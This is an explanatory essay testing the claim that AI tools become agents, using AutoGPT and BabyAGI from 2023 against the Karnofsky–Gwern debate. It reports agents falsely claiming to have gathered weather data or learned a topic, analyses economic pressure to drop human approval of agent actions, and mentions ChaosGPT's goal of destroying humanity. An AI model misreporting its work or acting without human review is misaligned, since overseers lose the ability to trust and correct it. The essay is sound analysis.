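# The AI agents of 2023 (AutoGPT, BabyAGI) as a test of whether tools become agents

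## The claim that tools become agents, and what would test it

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that hobbyists released in the spring of 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's launch of GPT-4. Each program sends its user's goal to a chat model (a language model trained to answer messages), acts on the reply or stores it, and prompts the model again, so a person doesn't have to type every instruction. Both programs quickly became famous but finished few of the tasks people gave them.

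They also bore on an old argument about AI safety. For more than a decade, writers had disagreed about whether a very capable AI could remain an adviser, working out answers and leaving people to act on them, or whether its users would eventually give it control. Some observers took the 2023 programs as proof that users would. Others took the poor results as proof that useful agency is hard to add to a model. Both could be right, because the argument combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

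### Karnofsky's two steps

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would act in the world to maximise some goal, and they wanted to work out beforehand how to give it a goal that people could live with. Karnofsky thought they had overlooked an alternative, which he illustrated with Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The software does not act to maximise any overall quantity, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

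He then reduced the difference to two short lists of instructions:

- **Tool:** (1) calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D; (2) show a person that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
- **Agent:** (1) calculate which action would maximise P, given D; (2) execute it.

The usual terms follow from this. A tool AI works out an answer or plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. An agent AI carries out the actions it has chosen in pursuit of a goal. The year before, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, Karnofsky had written the tool out as a few lines of code. In mathematical notation, the program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) takes every possible action a, predicts its outcome f(a, D), scores the outcome with a function U that it builds from the user's request, and keeps the winner:

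a* = argmax over a of U(f(a, D))

The last line of the program is report(a*). An agent would have execute(a*) there and could share every other line.

Karnofsky wanted tool AI to be "our default picture" of how very advanced AI would work. He pointed out that practically all existing software can run as a tool and usually does, and that such software kept surpassing people at new tasks without turning into anything else. He also had a less confident intuition that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, a programmer can always have the software stop after scoring. People could then inspect its predictions without fearing deliberate deception, and could even use it to study how to build a safe agent.

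Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year that building a planning tool involves all the difficult parts of building a safe agent: working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching a space of plans too large to check, and explaining the result to a human. He argued that building such a tool safely would therefore take much the same mathematics and specialists. He also denied that software naturally only gives advice, since computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone.

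Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) criticized the display step. It argued that realistic plans would read like "fund that research lab, send this email", and people could judge them only through the tool's own summary, so safety would depend on the quality of that summary. Armstrong rated a tool only slightly safer than an agent. His point about usefulness matters more for 2023. He thought a tool was very effective for finding a route between two towns, but an agent was much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments, where each step depends on the results of the last.

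### The switch from display to execute

Karnofsky's safety case depends on the two steps being separable. But if they are, whoever can set the second step to "display" can also set it to "execute". In his own example, IBM's question-answering system Watson ran in what he called "agent mode" when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

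Tallinn had made this point in the 2011 emails. He wrote that a purely predictive system is unstable because someone need only connect a "trivial" master program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out the replies. When he asked whether adding such a main loop would be easy, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". Tallinn also asked whether rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but didn't think it very relevant.

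Karnofsky's doubts rested mostly on how he expected people to behave. Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he considered "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He wrote that software remains an adviser until humans connect it to something that acts, and that they don't do that until they are very confident it is safe. This forecast could fairly easily prove wrong. By 2012 he was treating the opposite possibility, that developers might build agents in a race for power, as a reason for security measures against reckless developers, and he did not try to show that it wouldn't happen. He also described a benign case in which the operators of a tool that needs more data could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown those steps to work, which would in effect turn the tool into an agent gradually.

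Readers of the 2012 critique gave reasons to expect tools to become agents. In the LessWrong discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), one commenter listed driverless cars, trading algorithms and autopilots as machines that had already been given autonomy because of their speed and capability, and concluded that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another thought a tool AI "relatively easily turned into an agent AI". A third held that people build whatever they can, as they did the atomic bomb. A fourth reasonably objected that capability alone doesn't guarantee the attempt, since nobody, so far as anyone knows, has built a cobalt bomb or a planet-cracking nuclear weapon. But the same commenter allowed that those weapons need massive infrastructure and political will, whereas making an agent, once computers are powerful enough, takes only the knowledge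 of how to do it. On that view, an attempt becomes close to certain once a private person can afford to make one.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky reported that he no longer thought the tool–agent distinction was the hidden reason experts ignored the institute's worries. The longer document behind that post, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives a technical reason for his change of mind. He thought that with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and its developers adjust it according to how well they turned out, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but also a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He had in mind a system that learns to act from the start, whereas Tallinn imagined a finished tool with a loop around it.

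### Gwern's essay: why the pressure points towards agents

The fullest case for the claim is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer usually known as Gwern, who revised it for years. It argues that tool AIs tend to be turned into agent AIs because agents are more useful and more competitive. The "want" in the title is a joke about these incentives. The 2023 programs seemed to bear on this thesis, for which Gwern gives an economic argument and an argument from intelligence.

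The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of the total time that goes to a human who checks and approves, and let everything else become s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading algorithm's decisions, so h is 0.5 and even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. By the same law, some steps are too short to be worth eliminating. Removing one that takes a tenth of the time raises output by only about 11 per cent (Gwern rounds this to 10).

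The human's share of the time spent on a job grows as the machine improves. If a job takes ten minutes of machine time and ten minutes of human review, the human's share is half.

| Machine time | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times faster |
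| 0.1 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 101 times faster |

The temptation to remove the person is weakest when the AI is slow and becomes very large as the AI gets faster, even if nobody's attitude to risk changes. Gwern thinks the gain will at some point justify a replacement that is worse than the human in many respects, if it is much cheaper or faster.

Error rates can also favor turning tools into agents. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and the human picked among its suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square, and the human role shrank to preparing openings. Chess is an easy case for the thesis because, unlike in most office work,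 the rules never change and the result is never in dispute.

Gwern expects people to prefer agents systematically, "unless they're considerably worse". The arithmetic above shows why he needs that condition. In the middle row, a tool plus ten minutes of review yields a usable result every 11 minutes. An agent that runs alone for one minute would be eleven times faster if every result were usable without review. But if only one result in twenty is usable, and somebody has to spend ten minutes checking each one, a usable result takes 220 minutes, 200 of which are human review.

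The condition means that early failures don't refute the thesis. An agent that wanders off, repeats itself and finishes nothing is considerably worse than a chat model with an attentive user, so the thesis doesn't imply that anyone will prefer it. This is logically fair, but it makes the thesis hard to disprove, because the condition has no time limit. Gwern also lists other factors (regulation, fear of rare disasters, worry about correlated failures such as hacking) that may slow or stop adoption while "the pressure will always be there". A claim about pressure can't be proved wrong without some separate measure of how good the agents are.

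### Gwern's essay: whether agency makes a system smarter

The economic argument was already familiar in 2016. Gwern puts more weight on the argument that agents will also be more intelligent, because the ability to choose actions improves inference and learning. His short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and just give its answer, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do more where action helps. The proof assumes, as he notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, since without that data extra options give it more ways to make mistakes.

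The rest lists places where choosing helps. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on (attention) and how long to compute before it answers. A training process can choose which examples to learn from next. In one toy case that Gwern cites, choosing the examples cuts the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For example, to locate a cut-off point on a line to within one part in a thousand, a learner that gets random examples needs roughly a thousand of them, while one that always asks about the midpoint of the remaining stretch needs about ten.

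A further step is for a system to act on its surroundings and learn from the result. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game contained. In robotics, a data set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studies the data has nothing to learn from, whereas one that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve.

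I find the catalogue less decisive than its length suggests.

A system can use attention, longer computation and better-chosen training examples to produce an answer, then hand it to a person and stop. By Karnofsky's definition, it is still a tool. Only the outermost items, where the system acts on the world and learns from the results, separate agents from tools in the sense that matters for the safety debate. Gwern anticipates this objection, arguing that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system does better the more layers it controls. That trend is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how far extending a system's control remains worthwhile.

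He acknowledges that agents are harder to implement, can need far more computation to train, and may use data less efficiently. He describes reinforcement learning as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. His claim is about eventual performance with enough data and hardware, and it doesn't imply that a good tool quickly becomes a good agent. His reading list also includes an opposing view, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he summarises as the view that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

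### Why GPT-4 looked like a tool

OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, in March 2023. A language model estimates what comes next in a text. Software picks a continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce passages of prose or code. To make a chat model, developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies, until it responds to messages roughly as a helpful assistant would.

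Such a model is close to Karnofsky's tool in what it does with its output. Someone asks for a travel plan or a piece of code, reads the reply, and decides whether to use it. The model can write an email but cannot send it. It does not run between messages. By itself, it keeps no record of earlier conversations, and it can process only a limited amount of text per call, its context window.

The comparison with Google Maps fails at the calculation step, because a chat model shows no list of scored options and a user cannot see which alternatives it rejected or why. In a 2016 document, Karnofsky had already acknowledged this as a weakness of his earlier view, since modern machine learning made the transparency he had hoped for extremely hard to get.

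Chat models were also easier for hobbyists to turn into agents than Google Maps would have been. Google Maps outputs a route, and acting on a route takes a car with motors and sensors. A chat model outputs text, and much of what happens on a computer happens through text, such as commands, search queries, program code and messages. Acting on that text takes only a wrapper, which is ordinary code that prompts the model repeatedly, stores the results and runs the actions the model has chosen. This is almost exactly Tallinn's master program. Karnofsky had thought that hooking up a tool in this way would be neither easy nor tempting, but now anyone who could program a little and pay for access to the model could do it.

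Tallinn, though, had in mind a loop built around an oracle that could predict the consequences of its actions better than people can, and GPT-4 was not such an oracle. A system run in a loop has whatever ability its calculation step already has, but it must also notice and recover from its own mistakes, a job that the reader of a chat reply does without thinking.

### Three claims and their tests

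The thesis is that people will try to turn useful tools into agents, and that the resulting agents will outperform tools and displace them. Gwern argues for both claims. Readers in 2023 often also assumed that turning an existing tool into an agent takes little work. That idea appeared earlier in Tallinn's emails and in the 2012 comments, but Gwern's argument doesn't depend on it.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
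|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Soon after a capable model appears, many people connect it to goals and actions, and companies follow | People with access leave the model as an adviser, or wait until they have strong grounds to think the connection safe |
| Ease | A thin wrapper around an unchanged model finishes useful tasks reliably | Wrappers run but seldom finish anything useful, and success comes only after long engineering or after developers retrain the models to act |
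| Advantage | Once agents do work of comparable quality, users drop the tool version, and those who keep it fall behind | Competent agents are on sale and people still prefer advice, or teams of a person and a tool go on winning |

The attempt claim is the easiest to confirm, perhaps too easy, since a single enthusiast with a laptop is enough to confirm its weakest form. A stronger version would predict that many people try, that they keep trying after the first disappointments, and that firms with something to lose join in. Karnofsky made a specific forecast to the contrary in 2011, when he expected people to hold back until they were very confident of safety. A defender could say that he meant systems powerful enough to be dangerous, and that a hobbyist who connects an error-prone model to a web browser isn't ignoring any serious risk. That defence gets weaker as models become more capable.

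It is important to hold the model fixed when testing the ease claim. If a wrapper fails with one model but succeeds with a better one two years later, the wrapper was never the obstacle, and a believer may say that the conversion was always easy and the tool just wasn't good enough yet. But if the better model succeeds because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks, then the work went into making an agent, and the ease claim fails even though the agent exists. The two cases can look identical to a user, so telling them apart requires knowing what changed between the models, or running several wrappers on one model and one wrapper on several models.

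The advantage claim takes longest to test, and the 2023 agents provided little evidence for or against it because of Gwern's condition. It becomes testable when agents are no longer considerably worse than a tool operated by a person. That has to be measured by something other than adoption, because the argument would be circular if low adoption were both the evidence that agents are worse and the result their being worse is meant to explain. Measuring which tasks agents can finish, and how much human checking they need, would avoid this. If agents improved a great deal on those measures while people went on approving each step by hand, with no law or rare disaster to explain it, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

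## Spring 2023: chat models wrapped in autonomous loops

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By 2 April a game developer in Edinburgh and a venture capitalist in Seattle had each published a wrapper that kept a chat model working towards a goal with little or no input from its user. Neither man worked in AI research or altered the model, which ran on OpenAI's computers. Their programs sent it requests through a paid API.

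Developers building agents in spring 2023 could draw on earlier work. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 article in the newsletter Latent Space, traces attempts to make language models act back to 2021, when the developer Sharif Shameem had the older model GPT-3 operate a web browser and buy a pair of AirPods. About a year later NatBot, a program by the software entrepreneur Nat Friedman, showed how a model could make a restaurant reservation from one written instruction. Also in 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues described ReAct, a way of prompting in which the model writes a line of reasoning, names an action from a list, gets the result from the wrapper and then reasons again. LangChain, an open-source code library, made it easy to link prompts so that one answer became part of the next prompt. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services.

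People were connecting language models to actions well before GPT-4, as the attempt claim would predict. Latent Space thought planning was the new ingredient in the spring of 2023. The programs kept a to-do list, added to it and put it in order, and could continue indefinitely.

### Richards and Nakajima

Toran Bruce Richards had run a small studio, Significant Gravitas, since 2018, according to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*. He initially wanted an AI that would email him the day's AI news. He told the magazine Motherboard, as quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, that existing models struggled with long-term planning and couldn't refine their approach in response to feedback. His program, Auto-GPT, was meant to fix that. His first demonstration was much more ambitious than a news digest. It was an AI that would develop and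 run businesses to increase its user's net worth.

Auto-GPT's release date depends on what counts as the release. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* dates a first version, called EntrepreneurGPT, to 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, and Latent Space both say Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March.

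Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, had learned some programming at school but never became a developer. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, a podcast interview from later that year, he says he built small AI projects as a hobby, one or two a week, and that BabyAGI was about the seventieth. The idea came from HustleGPT, a craze in which people appointed ChatGPT as their business co-founder, gave it a budget of $100 and followed its advice. Nakajima noticed that the participants were mostly doing what ChatGPT told them to do, and asked himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?"

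HustleGPT was still a tool AI, but its users had more or less stopped making their own decisions before anyone had written wrapper code. Karnofsky had forecast more caution. The users were playing a public game with small sums, though, and might have been more careful with larger ones.

Nakajima gave himself a weekend to build an autonomous startup founder, modelled on his own working day. He works from the top of a task list, adds tasks as he finishes others, and occasionally reorders the list. He posted the result on Twitter on 28 March, and a friend jokingly called it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. He published the code on 2 April. In his write-up from the time, he named GPT-4 as its core model, though he said on the podcast that he thought he had built it before GPT-4 came out.

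*On AutoGPT*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Nakajima had the idea for BabyAGI and GPT-4 wrote the code. GPT-4 also wrote the write-up, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, according to a note at the top. VibecodedThis' *BabyAGI*, an anonymous blog post, reports that the work took about three hours over two days and roughly 50 prompts. This is compatible with Nakajima's own account of a weekend, but no better source confirms the figures. The version he put on GitHub had 105 lines of code, with LangChain removed. On the podcast, he said he usually got code from ChatGPT on his phone, ran it in an online editor, and pasted the working version into GitHub's web page because he didn't know how to use Git, the program developers normally use for this.

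This is the best evidence for the narrowest form of the ease claim. A person with little programming skill could build a working loop around a chat model in a few days at most by having the model write the code. This doesn't show whether the loop could do anything useful.

### Popularity and offshoots

Nakajima's first video quickly reached about a million impressions on Twitter. He went back to running his fund, and by the end of the next week he saw several dozen projects building on his 105 lines of code. Each had a team of two or three people, all better programmers than he was. He talked to investors about starting a company but decided he would rather invest in several of those teams.

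Auto-GPT spread even further, and within about two weeks it led GitHub's list of trending projects. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Dan Chen called it one of the fastest-growing projects in the site's history and noted that it had more stars than the programming language Python. OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards*, a later profile, reports more than 157,000 stars and 50,000 members on the project's Discord chat server. A GitHub star is a bookmark that takes one click, so these numbers measure curiosity rather than use. The dozens of teams are better evidence for the stronger version of the attempt claim, because they spent time on their attempts. Kahn also lists people who tried such programs for finding sales leads, researching products, preparing podcasts and debugging software.

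Companies were already working on the same idea. Kahn names two startups developing commercial AI assistants, Adept AI, which had raised $415 million, and Inflection AI, which had raised $225 million. He thought free programs might threaten them.

AgentGPT made Auto-GPT easier to run by putting a version of it on a web page, so users didn't have to install anything. Gizmodo found that it offered few controls and that the demo eventually shut itself off. Gizmodo also described Camel, an experiment in which another AI played the human who would otherwise have to supervise the agent.

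Research groups published related systems in the same weeks. In HuggingGPT, which Microsoft researchers helped to build, a chat model passes parts of a request to other models that can do things it can't, such as produce images. Researchers at Stanford and Google built a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model inside a wrapper, and ran it for several simulated days. Every character had an occupation, relationships and a plan for its day, and could store what it observed, draw conclusions from it and change the plan. The simulation used much the same parts as the hobbyists' programs (a loop, a memory and a plan), but to produce believable behaviour rather than to finish a job.

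ChaosGPT was the most notorious offshoot. In April somebody set up Auto-GPT with instructions to destroy humanity and, by thezvi's account, to cause mayhem and sow distrust along the way. Auto-GPT passed these goals to GPT-4, as it does with any text the user enters. ChaosGPT's capabilities depended on GPT-4's competence and on the actions Auto-GPT made available, such as searching the web, running code and posting tweets. A much more capable model could do a lot of harm by running code, but thezvi considered Auto-GPT harmless at the time.

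Nakajima had made a similar test by giving BabyAGI a goal that sounds innocent, to make as many paperclips as possible. The goal comes from the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which becomes so capable that it uses up everything else, including people. BabyAGI generated a warning that this was dangerous and made safety protocols its first task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued against Karnofsky's tool AI in 2012, commented approvingly. The caution must have come from GPT-4, because nothing in BabyAGI's prompts mentions safety. OpenAI had trained the model to answer messages responsibly, and its training texts no doubt included the paperclip story. Nakajima's version could not act on anything, so it could not have made paperclips.

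### How BabyAGI works

BabyAGI sends three kinds of prompt to the model. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces the whole loop, with the exact wording of each.

- **The execution call** contains the objective, the names of some completed tasks and the current task. The model replies with a result, in words.
- **The task-creation call** contains the objective, the latest result, the task that led to it and the names of all unfinished tasks. The model replies with new tasks, which must not overlap with the unfinished ones.
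- **The prioritization call** contains the objective and the list of waiting tasks. The model replies with the list in a better order, under an instruction not to remove anything.

Between calls the program keeps a task queue, an ordered list from which it always takes the first item, and a vector store, a database that finds text by meaning rather than by exact words. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in LangChain's version) chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Given a new passage, the vector store returns the stored ones whose numbers are closest. Nakajima used Pinecone, a commercial service, while LangChain's version uses a free vector store that runs on the user's own computer.

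In outline, the program does this:

```
queue = [first task]
store = empty vector store

repeat:
    task    = take the first item from queue
    context = names of the 5 stored tasks closest to the objective
    result  = model(objective, context, task)            # execution
    save result in store, labelled with the task's name
    new     = model(objective, result, task, queue)      # task creation
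    queue   = queue + new
    queue   = model(objective, queue)                    # prioritization
```

Suppose the objective is "Plan a Saturday trip by train from Edinburgh to Glasgow for a family of four", and the program starts, as usual, by making a to-do list. Three rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Task taken from the queue | Names sent as context | Result | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
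| 1 | Make a to-do list | None | "Find trains, choose sights, add up the cost." | Find trains; choose sights; add up the cost |
| 2 | Find trains | Make a to-do list | "Take the 9:15 from Edinburgh." | Choose sights; check for engineering works; book seats; add up the cost |
| 3 | Choose sights | Make a to-do list; find trains | "Start at the transport museum at 9:30." | Check for engineering works; book seats; check opening hours; find a place for lunch; add up the cost |

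After nine calls to the model, the plan has the family due at a museum in Glasgow fifteen minutes after leaving Edinburgh. The 9:15 train may not exist, because the program has no timetable and the model can only write what sounds likely. The times clash because the program looks up only the names of earlier tasks. The vector store holds the text "Take the 9:15 from Edinburgh", but the execution call in round 3 receives the words "Find trains" and no departure time. Asking the same questions in an ordinary chat would have worked better here, because the earlier answer would still have been in the conversation when the model chose the sights.

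LangChain's own demonstration has the same flaw. Its objective was a weather report for San Francisco. In the second round the model claimed to have gathered data and gave a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third it gave 60 to 70, but neither range came from a weather service. LangChain described BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks".

The queue is also likely to grow. Each round removes one task and adds however many the model proposes. If it proposes m tasks every time and the prioritization call keeps them all, then after n rounds the queue holds

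1 + n(m − 1)

tasks. In the weather demonstration m was 5, and the queue went from one task to five and then to nine. At that rate it would hold 201 after fifty rounds. "Publish the weather report" was last in the queue of five and last again in the queue of nine, further from the front than before. Nakajima's write-up, or rather GPT-4's, lists this among the risks, as "system overload". None of the three prompts asks whether the objective has been met, so the program stops when it reaches a limit that the user has set, or when the user interrupts it.

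The first BabyAGI barely qualifies as an AI agent, because the only thing it did without a person was send itself the next prompt. Kahn reports that it didn't execute its responses, and that other developers, including the LangChain team, soon made versions that did. In the thread *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described running a modified copy of BabyAGI on GPT-4 with the objective of becoming a machine learning expert. The first task was to learn about tensors, the arrays of numbers that neural networks work with. GPT-4's output included a claim that it had already learned about them and a short encyclopedia entry. It then generated a list of seven more things to study. The loop did not change the model, so GPT-4 would not have learned anything however long it ran.

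To make BabyAGI act, a developer has to give the execution call tools, such as web search, and write code that runs a tool when the model calls it. Auto-GPT had both the tools and the code from the start.

### How Auto-GPT works

Auto-GPT was a much larger program than BabyAGI, with about 7,300 lines of code in mid-April. Its developers described it on Significant Gravitas' GitHub page as an experiment in which GPT-4 "chains together" its thoughts to achieve whatever goal the user sets. BabyAGI divides the work among three short prompts, while Auto-GPT puts nearly everything into one long prompt and sends an updated copy at every step.

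Auto-GPT's user gave the AI a name, a role and a few goals. The example in the forum thread about the prompt had only one goal, to write a short story about flowers. The program then added a standing list of constraints. According to these, the model's short-term memory held about 4,000 words, and it should immediately save anything important to files. It must expect no help from the user and use only the commands on a numbered list. With these commands, the model could search Google, browse a website by supplying its address and a question to answer from the page, and start other GPT agents, each with a name, a task and a prompt, and send them messages. Auto-GPT could also copy code from GitHub, generate images and speak aloud.

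The last part of the prompt fixes the form of the reply. The model has to answer only in JSON, a strict text format with labelled fields that ordinary code can read. For the trip to Glasgow, a reply might look like this:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need real train times.",
    "reasoning": "The sights depend on when the family arrives.",
    "plan": "Search for times, then check opening hours.",
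    "criticism": "I should not assume weekday times apply."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": { "input": "Edinburgh Glasgow trains Saturday" }
  }
}
```

Only the command has any effect outside the conversation. The wrapper reads its name and arguments, runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The thoughts still influence the command, because a language model writes its reply in order and each part affects what follows. If it has just written that the train times are missing, it is more likely to choose a search than to start on the museums. The criticism field is meant to make it look for faults in its plan before it chooses a command. A sentence outside the format could stop the program, because the wrapper would have no command to run. The version of the prompt that Sequoia Capital reproduced therefore includes an instruction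 to make sure that Python can parse the reply.

Auto-GPT's memory has several layers. *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*, an overview Lilian Weng wrote in 2023 while working at OpenAI, compares the context window to short-term memory and an external vector store to long-term memory. A rough calculation shows why an agent needs both. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), or some 6,000 English words. Suppose the reply is allotted 1,600 tokens, the goals and commands take 1,500, and each completed step adds 350. The window is full after 14 steps, and the wrapper then has to leave something out. The omitted text comes back only if a search of the vector store retrieves it or the model opens the right file.

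By default, Auto-GPT waits for the user to approve each command. The user can also authorise a set number of steps, or switch to a continuous mode in which it runs until somebody stops it. Karnofsky's "display" and "execute" had therefore become settings of one program. Auto-GPT is a tool when it proposes one action at a time for a person to approve, though approving is unusually easy, and an agent when it runs without approvals.

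Gwern's arithmetic gives only a weak reason to drop human review here. If the model takes 30 seconds per step and the user takes 10 seconds to read and approve each one, a 50-step run takes about 33 minutes with approvals and 25 without, and the eight minutes saved are hardly worth the risk. The attraction of continuous mode is that the user can do something else for those 25 minutes. But Latent Space warned that the fully autonomous modes were very likely to go wrong and needed close monitoring, so the user would gain almost nothing.

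### What a long run cost

Each step also cost money. In April 2023 OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand tokens of input to GPT-4 and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output, for the version with the 8,000-token window. Take a run of 50 steps in which every call fills the window, with 6,400 tokens going in and 1,600 coming out:

- Input per step: 6.4 × $0.03 = $0.192
- Output per step: 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.096
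- Total per step: $0.288
- Total for 50 steps: 50 × $0.288 = **$14.40**

Two-thirds of this cost is for processing the goals, the command list and the history, which the wrapper has to resend at every step. Even if the model wrote only 300 tokens per step, the run would still cost $10.50. A wasted step costs as much as a useful one, so if an agent repeats the same search twenty times, the user pays for all twenty.

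Not counting the user's time, the loop cost a good deal more than typing the same 50 prompts into ChatGPT, which offered access to GPT-4 for a flat $20 a month. Users could also run the programs on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, at $0.002 per thousand tokens. The 400,000 tokens in the example would then cost 80 cents, but GPT-3.5 was noticeably worse and its window was only half as large. Some users had to use it because OpenAI was still restricting access to GPT-4 through its API.

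The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Kahn that the most immediate danger of these programs was accidentally running up large bills. The loops had no stopping rule and users paid by usage, so a program left running overnight could keep adding charges. Nakajima said he clearly warned users about this risk.

### What the wrapper adds and what it leaves to the model

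Weng describes such an agent as a language model that acts as a controller, with planning, memory and tool use around it. The wrapper supplies the memory, tools and persistence. It also prompts the model for a plan and provides a place for it, but the model generates every plan.

The model also supplies nearly all the judgement in the loop. It has to break the goal into steps, choose commands, interpret the results, notice when it is repeating a failed attempt and recognise when the job is finished. The wrapper can check that a reply is valid JSON and that its command is on the list, but not whether the command is sensible, so it will run pointless searches too. Auto-GPT's criticism field doesn't change this much, because the same model writes both the plan and the criticism, with the same information and often the same blind spots.

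A person planning the Glasgow trip in a chat would have noticed that the museum visit was scheduled before the train arrived, and pointed it out. The programs had little that could catch such mistakes in the user's place.

OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 to act as an agent, at least not in the way that earlier AI agents were trained. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Nakajima for Cognitive Revolution, said people had thought of agents as something DeepMind made, with intensive training that produced superhuman skill in a narrow domain and nothing outside it. GPT-4 had broad knowledge but only a chat model's training, and the hobbyists were asking it for dozens of replies in a row, each depending on the last.

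The wrappers contained so little intelligence of their own that they could work with different models almost unchanged. Latent Space noted that both programs could run on GPT-3, GPT-4 or any of the alternatives. A user who got access to a better model could switch to it by changing a setting, and all the planning and judgement would then come from the new model.

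## April 2023: the wave read as proof that tools become agents

On 8 April 2023, six days after Nakajima put BabyAGI's code online, West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right. He compared Karnofsky's 2012 view, that tool AI should be the default picture, with Yudkowsky's reply that tools are hard to build and not obviously what developers should or will make. He added Gwern's stronger prediction that tools would turn out less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. West asked because people on Twitter were arguing that Yudkowsky's bad past predictions meant nobody should trust him, and because some strategies for making advanced AI safe rely on it staying tool-like.

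Two days later Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, answered that it was "pretty clear now". He thought the default path of AI development led to almost exactly the kind of agent that Yudkowsky's institute had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building it. "Default" here means what happens if nobody organises to prevent it, so a law or a pact between companies that kept AIs in an advisory role would not prove him wrong. He also named observations that would prove him wrong, and gave a date for them.

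Kokotajlo was predicting that people would try to build agents. He was also predicting that they would succeed, since the institute feared agents that pursue goals competently. He mentioned no particular program and gave no detailed argument. In April 2023 there was much better evidence about what people were trying to build than about whether it would work.

In a footnote in the thread, a user called RobertM mentioned the hobbyists while discussing a lab that builds a very capable planner and declines to give it any means of acting. Even then, he wrote, the internet had shown that "the people will do it themselves, and quickly, too". This is the attempt claim in its plainest form, and it rules out an obvious reply from Karnofsky's side, that a lab could keep its model as an adviser. The lab controls only what it does itself, and anyone who can exchange text with the model can add the means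 of acting.

West also posted the question on LessWrong, as *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* A commenter there credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was "winning out", because people were turning such models into agents as fast as they could for the economic value. But one respondent on the Effective Altruism Forum thought both camps had been fairly wrong.

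### RobertM's doubt about the distinction

RobertM did not think the thesis addressed the important question. He called the tool–agent distinction "basically confused", for reasons that apply to any system that plans better than people do.

A useful plan steers the future towards a narrow set of outcomes. He argued that if a training method produces better plans than humans do, the resulting system must be aiming at something, and its aim will be friendly or unfriendly to people whatever developers call the system. It then hardly matters whether the system can act on the world itself, because a person who trusts a harmful plan and carries it out does the same harm.

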